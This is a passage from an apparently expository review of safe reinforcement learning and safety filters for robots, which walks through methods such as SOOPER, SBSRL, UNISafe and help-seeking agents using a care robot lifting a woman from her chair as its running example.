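where B is the smoothness bound from Gaussian process regression and φ, which is never negative, grows as the designer asks for a closer match. With B = 2, six coordinates, δ = 0.05 and φ at its lowest conceivable value of 0, M is already about 490,000. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. They call the formula a conservative worst case, and for the neural networks they claim no guarantee at all.

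Thirty models were enough for SBSRL in two standard simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The budget applied to the speed of rotation in the pendulum task and to the cart's distance from the centre in the cart task. Over five repetitions, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. When the researchers applied the limit only to the average model, the agent exceeded the budget in both tasks. SBSRL also reached a good policy on the pendulum sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

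The version in those main tests draws a new prediction at every step, which the theory does not cover. The version the theory covers, which uses the same 30 models throughout training, also had no violations. A third version, which draws new models after each episode, slightly exceeded the limit with the cart.

On the same kind of race car, again at 60 decisions a second, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with five neural networks. Because the car's sensors and motors respond with a delay, the networks also received the last few measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all. The team started training with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy and continued for 75 episodes, with three repetitions. The car improved on the recorded policy and stayed within a budget that allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the average of the five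 networks' cost forecasts had higher costs during training. In five simulated tasks, SBSRL also stayed within budget and earned more reward than SOOPER from the same starting data. Four researchers worked on both algorithms, and no outside team has yet repeated the comparison.

### Learning the safety filter as well

SOOPER and SBSRL both need a safe policy to start from. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, learns a safety filter inside a world model made of seven networks. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. It has to keep the agent away from failures and from any state and action for which the networks disagree too much.

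In each state, the filter divides the possible actions in two and permits only one side. If the action is a push between −1 and 1 and the filter permits pushes of at least 0.3, a proposed push of −0.2 becomes 0.3, the nearest permitted value. During training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent stays both safe and in familiar territory, and a penalty of 100 when the agent becomes unsafe or leaves that territory. There is an extra penalty for forbidding more than necessary. The filtered agent then collects real data, which expands the familiar territory, so the next filter can permit more.

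Eisele and colleagues count each failure, which is closer to what matters to a person than an average cost. On a cart that had to carry an upright pole to the edge of its track, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On that task and with a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods they tried.

The count leaves out the starting data. The cart needed 30,000 steps and the walker 4 million, which is at least 8,000 episodes. The researchers gathered these data without any safety limit, and every other action was random. They gave the competing methods the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair, but a care robot could not start this way. At ten steps a second, 4 million steps are 111 hours of handling a person, half of it at random. Eisele and colleagues note that records from any other policy could replace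 these data. Records of careful carers, the obvious choice, contain few of the odd movements that the filter has to learn to evaluate.

### Safety critics and the 40 per cent

Many agents have neither a fallback policy nor a filter proven safe. They rely instead on a safety critic, a network that predicts how much harm an action will lead to. Critics tend to underestimate rare harm. A conservative safety critic corrects this by deliberately predicting too much harm, but *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can overestimate harm nearly everywhere. The agent then cannot tell a hazard from a harmless place it has not visited, and stops improving.

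The Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates its overestimate of cost where its predictions are uncertain and the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain cases, it also estimates a cost by averaging those of similar recorded cases, giving closer ones more weight. If one neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 4, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the estimated cost is 1. This makes the critic more accurate if harm changes gradually. If the woman is steady at one pace but falls at a slightly faster one, the averaging hides that sudden change.

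Bethell and colleagues report about 40 per cent fewer safety violations. In the detailed results, this figure comes from comparing their agent with one that has no safety mechanism, on a single simulated task in which a car has to press the right button among hazards. Their agent's average cost per episode during training was 6.01, which is 37 per cent lower than the other agent's 9.50 but still above the budget of 5.

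| Agent in the button task | Cost in training | Cost in ten later runs | Runs that reached the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 9.50 | 71.4 | 90% |
| Safety critic | 5.96 | 0 | 50% |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.57 | 7.9 | 70% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.01 | 15.9 | 100% |

The ordinary and conservative critics both led to slightly lower costs in training than the new critic, but with the new critic the car finishes the task. In a harder version with more hazards, the agent with the ordinary critic incurred no cost in ten runs but never pressed the button. The agent with the new critic pressed it in every run, at an average cost of 13.6. Each contact with a hazard adds 0.2 to the cost, so it made about 68 contacts per run.

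A method can also build pessimism into the policy update. *SHAPO* looks for a slightly altered policy that would perform worse, computes the change that would improve it, and applies that change to the actual policy. In a simplified analysis, this gives rare unsafe actions more weight. Like the critics, SHAPO does not require a safe start or guarantee a limit on harm during training.

Because the tests count different things, their headline figures cannot be ranked against each other:

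| Method | Needed at the start | What the tests count | Proven limit during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | A safe fallback | Average cost of each policy | Yes, on expected cost |
| SBSRL | A policy safe in every initial model | Average cost of each policy | Yes, with Gaussian processes |
| ActSafe | A set of safe policies | Average cost of each policy | Yes, on expected cost |
| Dyna-SAuR | Varied recorded data | Failures after the starting data | No |
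| Uncertain Safety Critic | Nothing | Average cost per episode | No |

### Halfway through a lift

The proofs behind SOOPER and SBSRL assume a known safe start, calibrated models and a reset before every episode. A race car driving among tyres nearly meets these assumptions, but all three are harder to meet when a robot lifts a woman out of her chair.

At the start of a lift, the robot can safely fall back on leaving her seated and calling a carer. But SOOPER's theorem assumes that the fallback is at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state, not only the first. Stopping the robot meets this condition while she is sitting, but not once her weight has left the chair. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier algorithm, MASE, for relying on an emergency stop that in effect freezes the system in any state, and a robot has no such action halfway through a lift.

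The designer can write a better fallback, which lowers the person if she has barely risen and finishes the lift if she is nearly upright. Suppose the budget is one fall in 1,000 lifts. When she is 5 cm above the seat, the risk of a fall from lowering her is 0.0002. At 35 cm, the risk from finishing the lift is 0.0003. At 20 cm, her weight is neither on the chair nor over her feet, and the risk is 0.004 for lowering and 0.003 for finishing. Somewhere below 20 cm, SOOPER's forecast reaches 0.001 and the fallback lowers her again, so the robot stays within its budget but she never gets up.

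If 0.0025 of the estimated 0.003 risk is a penalty for the models' uncertainty, the robot may be able to raise the lift height in small steps, since data from 10 cm can reduce the uncertainty at 12 cm. The woman would have to go through many partial lifts, though recorded lifts by carers could reduce the uncertainty without involving her. If the risk at 20 cm really is 0.003, more data won't lower it. The robot then needs a different way of lifting, or somebody has to decide that the risk is acceptable given what happens if she stands up alone.

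Eisele and colleagues call a state viable if some policy can, with high probability, keep the agent out of failure from there for a given time. A car rolling down a slope too steep for its engine has not crashed yet, so its state is safe but no longer viable. Similarly, once the simulated walker had jumped, it could not avoid going too high, so the filter had to intervene before take-off. A lifting robot likewise has to intervene while the person is still on the chair. The filter's discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. At ten steps a second, this is ten seconds, which is long enough to cover a lift. At the race car's 60 steps a second, it is 1.7 seconds, which is too short.

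SBSRL suits the lift better in one respect, because it checks the whole movement in advance. If one of its models predicts too high a cost anywhere between the chair and standing, the robot does not begin. This protects her only from dangers that at least one model predicts. If her knee gives way at 20 cm and no model predicted it, SBSRL has no second policy to switch to, so the robot carries on with whatever its policy does in that state. SOOPER switches to the fallback, because the forecast is now far above the budget. But its switching rule compares the proposed action's forecast with the budget, not with the fallback's forecast. If continuing the lift carries a risk of 0.2 and lowering her a risk of 0.5, the robot lowers her. A designer would want the robot to take the action with the lower forecast in such a state. The Uncertain Safety Critic has a rule of this kind. When the predicted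 cost of an action is too high, the agent generates variations of it and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Any such choice depends on the forecasts, and so on how well their uncertainty is calibrated. SOOPER's practical version takes its uncertainty from an ensemble of networks. The ensemble that Singh tested on a walking robot understated its errors by a factor of 6.6 at a single step. If SOOPER's ensemble had been that far off in the earlier walk, the 2 points added for disagreement should have been about 13. The total would then have been 20 instead of 9, and the robot should not have taken the corner. A walking robot may stumble after such a mistake but can still switch to the slow walk a moment later, whereas during a lift the robot discovers the mistake at 20 cm.

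The easiest assumption to miss in these experiments is that the system can be reset. After each run, somebody puts the race car back at its starting line so that the next run begins under the same conditions. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that such manual resets are difficult in practice, and both teams leave learning without them to future work. The woman cannot be reset like the car. A fall would rule out another episode, and even if every lift goes well and she returns to her chair, she is more tired at the fifth than at the first, so the models are describing someone who has changed.

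Building the missing fallback may be easier than having the robot learn it. If she wears a slack sling hung from a ceiling hoist, the sling takes her weight whenever the robot stops, so stopping becomes an acceptable fallback at every height.

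## Safety filters for camera-guided robots, and errors in their uncertainty estimates

The networks that steered the race car received 45 numbers at each step. A robot that uses two cameras to watch a woman stand up receives far more, since even two colour images of 256 by 256 pixels contain 393,216 numbers, most of which describe furniture and wallpaper. Such a robot usually plans with a latent world model. An encoder compresses the images into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and a second network predicts how each action will change that list. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) reduced images of this size to 1,536 numbers in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*.

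A third network classifies latent states as safe or failed. It learns from recorded images that people have labeled, because nobody could write a formula that detects a falling person from pixel values. The classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

### States from which failure is still avoidable

A positive margin does not show that a state is also viable, with failure still avoidable. Latent safety filters test this by reachability analysis, which gives each state a value

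V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

where f(z, a) is the predicted next state. V is the smallest margin the robot will meet from z onwards if it always takes the safest action. If V is negative, failure is inevitable. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the standard name for the set of such states, the backward reachable tube.

Suppose the margin is the distance in centimetres between the woman's centre of weight and the edge of her feet, and it is now 8. If the robot keeps pulling, the margin will be 5 at the next step, but even the best action from there leads to −2, so the next state has a value of −2. If the robot eases her back towards the chair, the margin drops to 4 and then rises, so the next state has a value of 4. The present state therefore has a value of min{8, max(−2, 4)} = 4, which means she is still safe if the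 robot eases her back.

The robot carries out the action its ordinary policy proposes if the predicted next state has a value V above a small threshold δ. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the fallback policy's action, which is the one with the highest value. Here the filter blocks the pull, although a margin of 5 looks safe. V depends on the worst moment rather than a sum of penalties, so steady steps after a fall cannot make up for it.

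Each state contains 1,536 numbers, too many to compute V exactly, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm approximates it through trial and error inside the world model, where mistakes can't damage a real robot. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a camera-based filter of this kind for avoiding obstacles on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

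### Why the filter can classify an unseen danger as safe

A safety filter trained on a model's predictions inherits the errors in them. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that has to avoid a round area and a rectangular one. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When the model predicted such a drive, it showed the car jumping from the rectangle to somewhere safe. A filter trained on these predictions learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

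A home robot's records would have the same gap, since they might contain thousands of lifts and no falls. If every recorded lift ends with the woman upright, the model may predict that a clumsy sideways pull will also leave her upright.

### Counting ignorance as a failure

The filter that Seo and colleagues built, UNISafe, treats a prediction without support in the data as a failure in itself. An ensemble of five networks (ten for the car) predicts the next latent state, and the networks' disagreement u becomes an extra coordinate of the state. The margin is then

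ℓ(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. Once u exceeds ε, the margin is negative even if the classifier finds nothing wrong. The rest of the reachability calculation stays the same, so the filter also keeps the robot out of states from which it could no longer avoid unfamiliar ones. A plain detector would only raise an alarm on arrival.

To measure ignorance separately from chance variation, Seo and colleagues merge the networks' predictions into one distribution, take its entropy (a measure of spread), and subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose two networks predict positions for the woman's shoulder that are 3 cm apart. If chance variation gives each prediction a standard deviation of 3 cm, the result is 0.12. If the standard deviation is only 0.5 cm, the result is 0.69, the maximum for two networks. The variance of the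 two predicted positions is the same in both cases.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on held-out recordings, using 30 for a robot arm playing Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a tower. For each recording, they found the level below which 90 per cent of the uncertainties lay, then set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. A new run of the same kind then has at least a 90 per cent chance of staying below ε on at least 90 per cent of its steps. They also considered using the highest uncertainty in each recording, but that set ε so high that too many unfamiliar steps fell below it. With either method, the guarantee limits only false alarms, not how many unfamiliar steps go undetected.

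### Tests with a car, blocks and a Jenga tower

In the first test, the car's data were 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden region. With the calibrated threshold, the filter classified 5 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. When the researchers raised ε by 0.3, that share rose to 56 per cent. A version that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar classified 44 per cent as safe, because the car's false predictions were of familiar-looking states.

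The second test added 50 random drives, some of which hit an obstacle. A plain latent filter, which does not use the uncertainty, classified 30 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe. In drives from 181 difficult starting points, where the car faced the obstacle, the plain filter kept the car safe 63 per cent of the time and UNISafe 82 per cent. With 500 random drives, the two filters were equally accurate. However, about 7 per cent of that dataset consisted of failures, and a care robot cannot collect examples of falls at close to that rate.

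Next, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, using only the variance of the predicted means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

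The last version had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. With UNISafe, the robot failed half as often as it did without a filter, but it still failed in one attempt in five.

The Jenga experiment used a real robot arm and a training set of 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in a failure. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82 per cent of the replays with the plain filter and in 8 per cent with UNISafe. A replayed sequence does not adapt after the filter intervenes, so this test does not measure how often a robot using the filter would finish a game.

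If even the fallback's action has an uncertainty above ε, UNISafe halts the robot so that a person can take over. A block in a new colour did not trigger a halt, but images very unlike the training data did. Halting is harmless in front of a Jenga tower, but a robot helping a woman out of her chair cannot safely stop when she is halfway up. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances, and they claim no guarantee for the filter as a whole.

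### Obstacles that the encoder leaves out

All of UNISafe's networks take the same latent state as input, so their predictions cannot disagree about something the encoder has dropped. Encoders do drop information, because a world model's encoder learns to keep whatever helps predict the next latent state, which may not include a walking stick on the floor.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested a safety filter in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball past a block visible to the camera. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter, which used the planner's latent state, made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It rejected the push in both scenes in 484 pairs and allowed it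 in both in the other 116.

This filter was calibrated to accept 2 per cent of dangerous actions, and overall it did. But it accepted 15 per cent of the actions that would lead to a collision caused by the block. The overall rate was still 2 per cent because most of the dangerous actions involved a wall, which the latent state did represent.

Adding the safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped, since the resulting filter distinguished only 10 per cent of the pairs. A separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels, distinguished 86 per cent and accepted 3 per cent of the block collisions. It also refused fewer safe actions, 16 per cent instead of 30. With this filter the ball reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, as many as with no filter, while the filter on the planner's latent state cut that to 39 per cent. However, contact with walls was more frequent, occurring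 in 6 per cent of episodes instead of 1. These results come from one maze and one world model. In a home, the separate encoder would learn to keep information about the walking stick only if somebody had labelled recordings in which a stick caused trouble.

### Uncertainty that falls while the error grows

Even when the latent state contains the relevant information, the ensemble's disagreement can stop tracking the prediction error as predictions get longer. UNISafe's fallback learned from predicted sequences of up to 30 steps. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined 50-step sequences from the same family of world models in four simulated tasks, which included a walking and a hopping robot. They started from the states with the lowest and highest disagreement and compared the predicted body positions with those a simulator produced for the same actions.

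When predictions started from unfamiliar states, the networks' disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the position error kept growing. From familiar states, the disagreement stayed low throughout, and the error also grew. The predictions seem to drift towards regions that the training data cover well, where the networks agree. With a model that used body measurements instead of images, predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable and the disagreement stayed high. Berger and colleagues measured the gap between uncertainty and error directly, but they base their account of the drift on two-dimensional plots and call it an observation, not a definitive finding.

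UNISafe is partly protected from this. V keeps the lowest margin along a sequence, so an early spike above ε still counts after the disagreement has faded. During operation, the filter also starts each check from a fresh image and tests the disagreement only one step ahead. But a sequence that begins in a familiar state and gradually goes wrong produces no spike, and V is trained on such sequences.

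The world models also systematically overestimated reward in long predictions made without new images. These predictions drift towards regions that the training data covers well, and a trained robot probably performs well there, so the drift raises the predicted reward. For example, a predicted lift could begin with an awkward twist and end, twenty steps later, with the woman standing as she does in the recordings. Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in how these models represent images, and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove it.

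### The order and the size of errors

The walking robot's ensemble that Singh tested had a different fault. It ranked errors well but understated their size. How much this matters depends on how a method uses the estimates. UNISafe sets its threshold, ε, at a percentile of recorded uncertainties. If every uncertainty were ten times too small, ε would be too, and the same steps would count as unfamiliar. UNISafe therefore mainly needs uncertainties to be ranked correctly, and the drift in long predictions destroys that ranking. A method that subtracts disagreement from reward, or adds it to a predicted cost, also needs the size to be right.

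In Singh's test, the uncertainty estimates were too low by a factor that grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. A designer could make up for a constant factor with a heavier penalty, but here a weight that suits the first step is far too light later on. Training fully separate networks helped only a little. One-standard-deviation ranges should contain the truth 68 per cent of the time. On recordings withheld from training, with each network continuing from its own predictions, the ranges at 100 steps did so 48 per cent of the time for separate networks and 42 per cent for networks that shared parameters.

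Even a good ranking of errors may be less impressive than it seems, because errors grow with every step ahead, so counting the steps would also rank them to some extent. Singh found that the ensemble's disagreement ranked errors better than the step count from eight steps onwards. Its lead over another readily available signal, the size of the predicted movement, was clear in shorter recordings but not in the planned test on whole recordings. Singh did not train a policy with the ensemble, so how its faults would affect a robot in practice is still unknown.

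### Why an optimising policy finds the errors

Tests on recorded data are likely to understate the danger, because a policy picks the actions with the highest predicted value, and these tend to be the ones the model overestimates. Suppose ten ways of pulling the woman up all have a true value of −1, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest predicted value among the ten is then about 2.1 on average. With a hundred ways to choose from, it is about 4.0, so a longer search makes the chosen pull look better even though its true value is still −1.

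Subtracting the ensemble's disagreement from the predicted value corrects only errors on which the networks disagree. Suppose an ordinary pull has a predicted value of 5 and a disagreement of 0.5, a jerk has a value of 9 and a disagreement of 6, and a twist has a value of 8 and a disagreement of 0.2. The jerk and the twist would both injure the person, but the networks largely agree on the twist's mistakenly high value. After the subtraction the scores are 4.5, 3 and 7.8, so the policy chooses the twist instead of the jerk.

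In the block task, Seo and colleagues found that the plain filter's fallback chose unfamiliar actions whose safety the filter overestimated. Two standard methods that lower the estimated values of actions outside the data, without measuring uncertainty, failed more often than the plain filter, with failure rates of 33 and 41 per cent compared with 30 per cent.

### Adjusting caution to observed errors

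A robot can check its world model without an ensemble by comparing the model's predictions with what happens next. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measure prediction error as the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new image. Their filter draws a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest V it can find inside the ball. When the predictions have been accurate, the ball is small and the filter seldom interferes.

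Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. It begins with a target miss rate α, say 20 per cent, and uses the 80th percentile of past errors. After each step it updates a working rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not. With λ at 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.20 to 0.16, so the next radius is the 84th percentile. A step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Four good steps therefore cancel one miss, which keeps misses near one in five over a long run, even if conditions change. A separate calibration on whole recordings caps the radius, because the search would otherwise reach latent states that correspond to nothing physical.

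Cao and Bansal tried this on a simulated version of the waxed floor, a zone where a car travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, so it did not intervene in time and the car crashed. The car also crashed with a filter that adjusts its threshold by checking whether its safety values agree from one step to the next, because the same mistaken model produced both values. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car clear of the obstacle.

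Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to shelve a globe without knocking over a vase. Their filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When they disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar, and Cao and Bansal's filter completed more of the tasks.

They also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded successes and failures under four filters. When the recorded action was a sudden jerk, both their filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures. When the images arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the other filters but within the arm's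 limit of 67 milliseconds.

The weakness of this approach is that the filter can respond to an error only after it occurs. The car had room to turn between the edge of the slippery zone and the obstacle. But if a woman's knee gives way as she puts her weight on it, the first large error appears when she starts to fall. If the encoder leaves out her walking stick, the stick is missing from both the predicted and the observed latent state, so the error stays small until the robot hits the stick.

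Cao and Bansal call their method reactive and offer no formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the simulated arm's settings and a run of 100 steps, this happens on at most 47 per cent of the steps, with 95 per cent probability. The bound assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter starts making corrections that those runs never contained.

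### Failure detection in vision-language-action models

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and directly outputs the robot's movements. Training an ensemble of five would be very expensive. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make an ensemble from a single model. They add small random changes to some of its weights to get four variants, then measure how much the variants' movements differ from each other and from the original's. The idea is that training constrains the response to a familiar scene so tightly that small changes to the weights hardly affect it.

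The tests covered 6,000 simulated runs in which the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings had changed. In one failure, the arm picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had been during training. On average, a failed run had a higher disagreement score than a successful one in 87 per cent of comparisons, against 81 per cent for a method that repeats the model's random choice of movement. In the hardest set, with objects in new positions, the failed run had the higher disagreement score in 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. When the detector caught a failure, the run was already 56 per cent complete on average.

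The figure was 86 per cent on a real arm trained with a green cup and tested with a black one. A detector that measured only how unfamiliar the model's internal features were reached 95 per cent, although it had averaged 74 per cent in the simulations. Lee and Har suggest that with one task and one changed object, unfamiliarity and failure nearly coincide. The best size for the random changes was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 gave scores worse than guessing. Lee and Har describe the method as training-free, but they used ten recorded failures to find the right setting.

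Other monitors read the model's internal activity. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found that simple probes of this activity detected failures at least as well as a separate vision-language model watching the robot. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recorded failures, and checks for unusual internal features and for successive plans that contradict each other. *ReAP* (2026) estimates the risk of an action before the robot carries it out, which is necessary if the action could hurt someone. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also predicts the kind of failure, so that the robot can choose a suitable correction. On new tasks, its stated limits on missed failures and false alarms held in at most 86 per cent of runs, so even in the best case they were wrong about one time in seven. The limits of the methods it was compared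 with held in at most 21 per cent of runs.

Detectors with this accuracy would be hard to use in practice. In simulation, the rates at which Lee and Har's detector caught failures and cleared successes averaged 76 per cent. Suppose both rates were 76 per cent and one lift in 100 went wrong. Over 1,000 lifts, the detector would catch about eight of the ten failures and raise 238 false alarms, each of which might interrupt a lift that was going well. The detector also looks for failure at the task, which can leave out injury. In the cup test, a run failed if the cup was not in the box within a set number of steps or if somebody had to stop the arm for safety. By the first criterion, a lift that left the woman standing but bruised her arm would count as a success.

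## Asking a person for help

A failure detector can only stop a bad lift, while a person can often suggest a better one. Suppose a robot is about to help a woman out of her chair by her left arm, but asks her daughter first. The daughter tells it to use the right arm because the woman had surgery on her left shoulder in the spring. The robot could otherwise have discovered this danger only by pulling the arm. Even the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent must choose between two untried actions and one is ruinous, is easy if the agent can ask someone who knows which one to avoid.

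The robot still needs a rule for when to ask, and the rule should let it ask less often as it learns.

### Asking when a state is far from past ones

Plaut and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, build such a rule around a default learner, an ordinary learning algorithm that does well when no mistake is permanent. At each step the agent does the following:

1. The default learner proposes an action.
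2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has asked before and the helper chose this same action. It measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If that distance is above a threshold ε, the agent asks, does what the helper would do, and stores the state with the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. With a fixed probability it also asks what the helper would have done, so that the default learner can improve.

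Step 2 compares only states with the same action, so the robot may ask for help even at a familiar chair. If the helper has always lifted the woman from the front there and the default learner now proposes lifting from the side, the nearest recorded side lift may be far from the current state.

The rule depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, which is that knowledge transfers between similar states. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and m(s) for the helper's action there. Then for any two states s and s′,

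|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Both terms on the left concern the present state s, one with the action the helper would choose there and the other with the action the helper chose in s′. If L is 0.01 and a new chair is at a distance of 0.2 from one where the helper demonstrated a lift, repeating that lift adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

The agent needs an encoding in which the distance between two situations reflects how much their danger differs. It does not need to know L, and it never observes a reward. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable encoding would have to place the two far apart. A robot whose encoding omits friction will not ask for help with a waxed floor, because the encoding places it close to an ordinary one.

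### What the proof guarantees

The proof separately bounds the number of mistakes and the risk each one adds. The default learner limits how often the agent's action differs from the helper's. The threshold limits the risk added by each difference to Lε, because the record always contains a similar state with the same action. If the agent uses a smaller ε for longer runs, the total added risk can approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

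Low risk then leads to high reward. One irreparable mistake can lose at most the reward of all the remaining steps, so over T steps the agent's reward falls short of the helper's by at most about T times the total added risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that this shortfall grows no faster than T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), apart from constants and a logarithm, where n is the number of dimensions of the state. They compare the agent with the helper's own run from the same starting state, so the shortfall includes all the reward lost through ruinous early mistakes.

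The exponent is below 1, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. With many dimensions it does so extremely slowly:

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Bound on the shortfall after a million steps | How much longer a run must be to halve the bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 256 times |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 4.2 million times |

The number of questions grows with the same exponent, so questions also become rarer over time. But the bound on questions has an extra term, the largest distance between any two states the agent meets, raised to the power n. If that distance is 2 and n is 10, the term is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The bound for a million steps is then far above a million, so it does not rule out the robot asking at every step.

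Even without that term, the limit allows a great many questions. At ten steps a second, a million steps take about 28 hours, and 534,000 questions in that time would mean more than five a second. With a single dimension, the robot would ask one every three seconds. A designer could count each whole lift as one step, but at ten lifts a day a million lifts would take 274 years. These are worst-case limits, and a real robot might ask much less. Plaut and colleagues say that the number of questions grows barely slower than time when n is large, and they do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They expect recorded data to help a great deal, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space of states with questions. For a care robot, the data could be recordings of carers performing lifts.

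### Why similarity is not enough

Asking also fails if the helper's answers follow no pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues proved this a year earlier in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their counterexample, the state is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random at every step, and the agent has two actions. They divide the range into short sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, while the other carries a risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. The agent can't use what it learns about one section to infer which action is safe in the next.

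Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent takes a million steps. The wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong on about 45 per cent of steps. Its chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the helper would be certain to get through.

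Asking more questions would solve this case, but a longer run allows a harder case with more sections. In general, if the number of questions an agent asks grows more slowly than the length of the run, its worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1. Local generalisation holds throughout the counterexample, so it is not enough by itself to keep the agent safe.

For the robot, this would be like helping a woman whose safe side for lifting switched unpredictably with every fraction of a millimetre of seat height. Real people are more regular. If the left side is safe up to some height and the right side is safe above it, the robot only has to learn that height. Theorists measure such regularity by the VC dimension, the largest number of states for which the policies under consideration can produce every combination of actions. Here it is 1, because no policy of this kind can choose "right"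 for a low seat and "left" for a higher one.

The positive results require either that this dimension is finite and the states are not concentrated on a few points, or that the policies meet a stricter limit. The helper's policy must also be among those the agent considers. So the designer has to know roughly what kind of rule the helper follows before the robot starts asking for help.

### Mentee

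An agent can also decide when to ask for help by estimating how much it would learn, rather than by measuring distances. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated, and they designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a helper. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible worlds and to the helper's possible policies. It then calculates how much these probabilities would change, on average, if the helper took over for a while. The larger the expected change, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control.

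If a robot considers two theories about a woman's shoulder equally likely, and watching a carer lift her would show which is right, the expected gain is 1 bit of information. If the robot is already 99 per cent sure of one theory, the expected gain is only 0.08 bits. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in any world a computer program can describe, Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the helper's. Unlike an imitator, Mentee can do better than its helper.

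They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points at every step from then on. The helper knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. In 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on about 6.7 per cent of steps. It scored higher than the helper, and higher than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

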